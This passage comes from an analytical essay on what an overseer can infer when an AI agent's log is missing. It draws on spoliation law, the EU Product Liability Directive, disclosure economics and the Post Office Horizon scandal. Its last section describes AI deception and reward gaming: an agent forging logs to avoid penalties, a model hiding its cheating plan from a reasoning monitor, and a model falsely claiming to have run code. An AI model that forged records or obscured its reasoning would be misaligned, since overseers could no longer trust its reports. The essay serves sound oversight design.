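The rule's drafters explained that a careless party may lose evidence that would have helped it, and that an adverse inference could then distort the result more than the lost data would have. Before the rule, several American appeals courts had allowed the inference for negligence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*. The rule did not change the law on physical evidence. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a court threw out a man's claim over an allegedly faulty car because the car was gone before the company could examine it. The court did not need to find bad faith, because the company could no longer defend itself properly.

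The drafters' reasoning needs adjusting for AI systems. A litigant's carelessness with email is weak evidence of whether it broke a contract, but an AI agent that carelessly loses its log may have been careless with the customer records too. The loss is therefore some evidence of poor work, even if the agent hid nothing.

Restoring the evidence is usually better than arguing about who is to blame. Cen and colleagues recount an example from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the newspapers' lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on computers that the company supplied. Search results that had taken more than 150 hours to collect then disappeared, and each side blamed the other. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching itself. In the database case, the manager should first ask for the provider's record and a direct comparison of the two servers. If the record and the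 comparison answer her question, she can decide about the move without knowing why the log disappeared.

### Europe's new presumption

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers software, including AI systems, links disclosure to the burden of proof. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a compensation claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take account of trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which discourages data dumps.

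Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer meant to hide anything. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely, and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

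Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date, so nobody can rely on it in the first days of December 2026. The operations manager's company could not use it even later, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. Her company would have to write a similar presumption into its contract with the developer.

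### Why silence should reveal bad news

Economic theory supports the presumption against a silent manufacturer. Grossman and Milgrom's models of verifiable disclosure show why a party with favourable evidence should want to reveal it. In a simple example, many agents each have a verified test score from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally common. Each agent wants the overseer to think its score is high. If she assumes that silent agents average 50, every agent above 50 will reveal its score. The remaining silent agents then average 25, so every agent above 25 will reveal its score too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only an agent with a score of 0 has no reason to reveal it.

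The argument assumes that the overseer knows every agent has a score, that revealing it costs nothing, that nobody can forge one, and that she draws the right conclusion from silence. Ronald Dye examined the first assumption in 1985. If some agents have no evidence, an agent with a bad score can stay silent and pass for one of them. When a share *q* of agents has no score, those with scores below

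100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

stay silent. If a quarter of agents have no score, everyone who scores below 33 can hide. If only 1% have none, the cut-off falls to about 9. Making evidence more reliable therefore also leads more agents to disclose it.

People often fail to draw the right conclusion when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, and many guessers guessed too high when the first player said nothing. They improved when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. An overseer could practise in a similar way on staged moves, seeing each missing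 log after she has decided.

Outside the laboratory, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found in *To Review or Not to Review?* that films withheld from critics before release earned more at the box office than comparable films. Some filmgoers apparently did not take the lack of reviews as a sign of poor quality.

### What a missing log shows

The overseer can calculate how sceptical to be. Let *π* be the probability of misconduct before she learns that the log is missing, *w* the share of guilty agents that fail to produce a log, and *ℓ* the share of innocent agents that lose theirs. Then

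P(misconduct | no log) = *πw* / (*πw* + (1 − *π*)*ℓ*).

Suppose one move in ten involves misconduct, and guilty agents withhold the log 80% of the time. Of 1,000 moves, 100 involve misconduct, and 80 of those have no log. If innocent agents lose their logs 5% of the time, the other 900 moves add 45 missing logs, so 80 of the 125 missing logs, or 64%, come from moves involving misconduct. If innocent agents lose their logs 40% of the time, those 900 moves add 360 missing logs, and the share involving misconduct falls to 80 of 440, or 18%.

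| Innocent agents that lose their logs | Probability of misconduct when a log is missing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 10%, the same as before |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, and only the reliability of the logging changes. An overseer who treats a missing log as near proof of misconduct is usually wrong in the last three rows. A dishonest agent would prefer to misbehave where logs often fail, so the overseer should measure the loss rate for each server and type of task instead of using one average.

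Cen and colleagues describe a case like the one in the last row. Canadian immigration officers used software that displayed applicants' details in spreadsheets, which the government deleted every day. When a refused applicant asked for hers, it no longer existed. Since the government deleted every spreadsheet whether or not the decision was fair, the missing spreadsheet could not count against the officer. But without it the applicant could not check the decision, and only keeping the records longer would fix that.

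### Reliable logs before harsh inferences

A company therefore has to make its logging reliable before it can infer much from a missing log. Even a complete file may lack what the overseer needs. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) lists choices engineers make long before any dispute. Engineers may record one request in 100, keep records for 30 days or 400, or store the name of the person who approved an action but not how long that person looked at it. If the system records only one request in 100, the overseer can infer almost nothing about the agent from a missing record of a particular command.

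European law will eventually require some of this. The AI Act requires providers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems, and organisations that use those systems to keep the logs for at least six months. ComplexDiscovery notes that these duties, like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, have not yet taken effect. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final ballot in August 2026.

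The manager's company can start right away. It can have a separate program write each entry to storage that the agent can't change, and number the entries so that a gap is visible. It can then run practice moves that it knows are sound and count the missing logs. As with planted faults, 60 moves in a row with no missing logs would point to a loss rate below about 5%.

Keeping everything indefinitely would conflict with users' privacy. A court ordered OpenAI to retain even chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI appealed on privacy grounds. The parties later negotiated a narrower arrangement that replaced the order.

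### Presuming that the computer was right

In Britain's Post Office scandal, courts trusted a record too much. From 1999 the Post Office's branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches cover these shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

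Until 2000, anyone who used computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster could challenge the presumption in principle, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports and detailed transaction records. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied.

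In *Hamilton v. Post Office* (2021), the English Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating shortfalls shown by Horizon, its unreliable accounting system, as real losses and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. The judgment also describes how the Post Office's own barrister warned it in 2013, after he heard of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults. Nobody outside the Post Office knew the minutes existed, so no outsider could draw an inference from them.

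The presumption kept courts from comparing how often theft and software faults cause shortfalls. Suppose that in a given year, theft causes shortfalls at one branch in 1,000 and software faults cause them at two in 1,000. A shortfall is then twice as likely to come from a software fault as from theft. A court that presumes the software works sets the second figure to zero, so every unexplained shortfall looks like theft.

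In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions at once. Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025. It wanted to focus on software-generated evidence and leave out routine digital material such as text messages and photographs.

The same danger arises when an AI's log is used as evidence against a person. If an agent's log lists an administrator as having deleted 40 customer records, the company should not discipline him on that basis alone. It should first have to show that the log is reliable, and give him the agent's error reports and a list of every account that could have edited the log.

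### Who has to prove what

Whoever relies on a claim should normally have to support it. An agent seeking approval and its developer should have to show that the work is sound, while anyone who accuses either of them of hiding evidence should have to prove it. A missing log can therefore justify refusing approval even when it is far from proving misconduct.

The overseer can set the level of doubt at which she refuses by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the work is bad, *H* the cost of approving bad work and *C* the cost of refusing good work. Refusing is cheaper on average when

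*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The table applies this to three decisions, using invented costs and the two probabilities from the earlier example. It is simplified so that misconduct is the only way the work can be bad.

| Decision | *C* | *H* | Refuse above | Logs often lost (18%) | Logs rarely lost (64%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a reformatted internal report | £50 | £100 | 33% | Approve | Refuse |
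| Reuse a repaired test database | £100 | £500 | 17% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Switch off the old server | £200 | £20,000 | 1% | Refuse | Refuse |

For the old server, even the original 10% is far above the limit. The manager should refuse without inferring anything from the missing log, because nobody has shown her that the customer records are intact. An adverse inference changes the decision mainly when the stakes are moderate. She can therefore protect the company from the worst mistakes even if the logging is imperfect, but she needs good logging before she accuses anyone.

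By default, she could first ask for the log or a substitute and set a deadline. If neither arrives, she would approve only work that the company can easily undo and whose probability of being bad is below the limit. She would refuse anything irreversible until someone provides independent evidence, whatever the reason the log is missing. The developer could always rebut her doubts, as a manufacturer can under the European directive. To withdraw the agent from service for concealment, she would need more than the missing log, because even a 64% probability of concealment leaves a 36% chance that the agent hid nothing.

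The refusal should also be hard to waive under pressure. If a manager approves every move without a log because the company is in a hurry, the developer has little reason to repair the logging.

### Side effects of punishing silence

If a company uses these refusals to train the agent, the agent may learn to avoid looking silent instead of learning to keep good records. Suppose it loses *S* points of reward for a missing log and *F* points if someone catches it forging one, which happens with probability *d*. Forgery then costs less on average when

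*dF* < *S*.

If checks catch one forgery in five, the penalty for forgery must be more than five times the penalty for silence to deter forgery. Raising only the penalty for silence makes forgery more attractive. Even an honest agent that lost its log in a disk fault could gain by writing a plausible one from memory and presenting it as the original.

A model penalised for failing to produce a record would probably sometimes produce a false one. The existing evidence for this is indirect, because none of the researchers cited here imposed such a penalty. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model went on cheating but stopped revealing the plan. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues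 rewarded critics for persuading a weakened judge, and the critics often invented quotations. Transluce, a research laboratory, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code on a laptop it did not have.

The other likely side effect is dumping, where the agent discloses so much that the important evidence is hard to find. The drafters of Rule 37(e) said that American companies had reacted to severe and inconsistent penalties for lost data by spending too much on keeping it, and gave this as a reason for limiting the penalties. An agent that loses reward for every undisclosed item has a similar reason to send all 1,000,000 log entries. The company can reduce this incentive by scoring the agent on whether a reader finds the planted fault within a fixed time, so that burying the important entry lowers the agent's score as much as leaving it out.

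A developer also has an advantage in training that no court has, because it controls the environment and knows whether each log exists. It can therefore penalise an agent for withholding a log without penalising one that has none to give. In some practice moves, the developer can break the logging on purpose and give full marks to an agent that reports "there is no log for this move". In real work, a separate program should write the logs, so that an agent has nothing to gain from inventing one.
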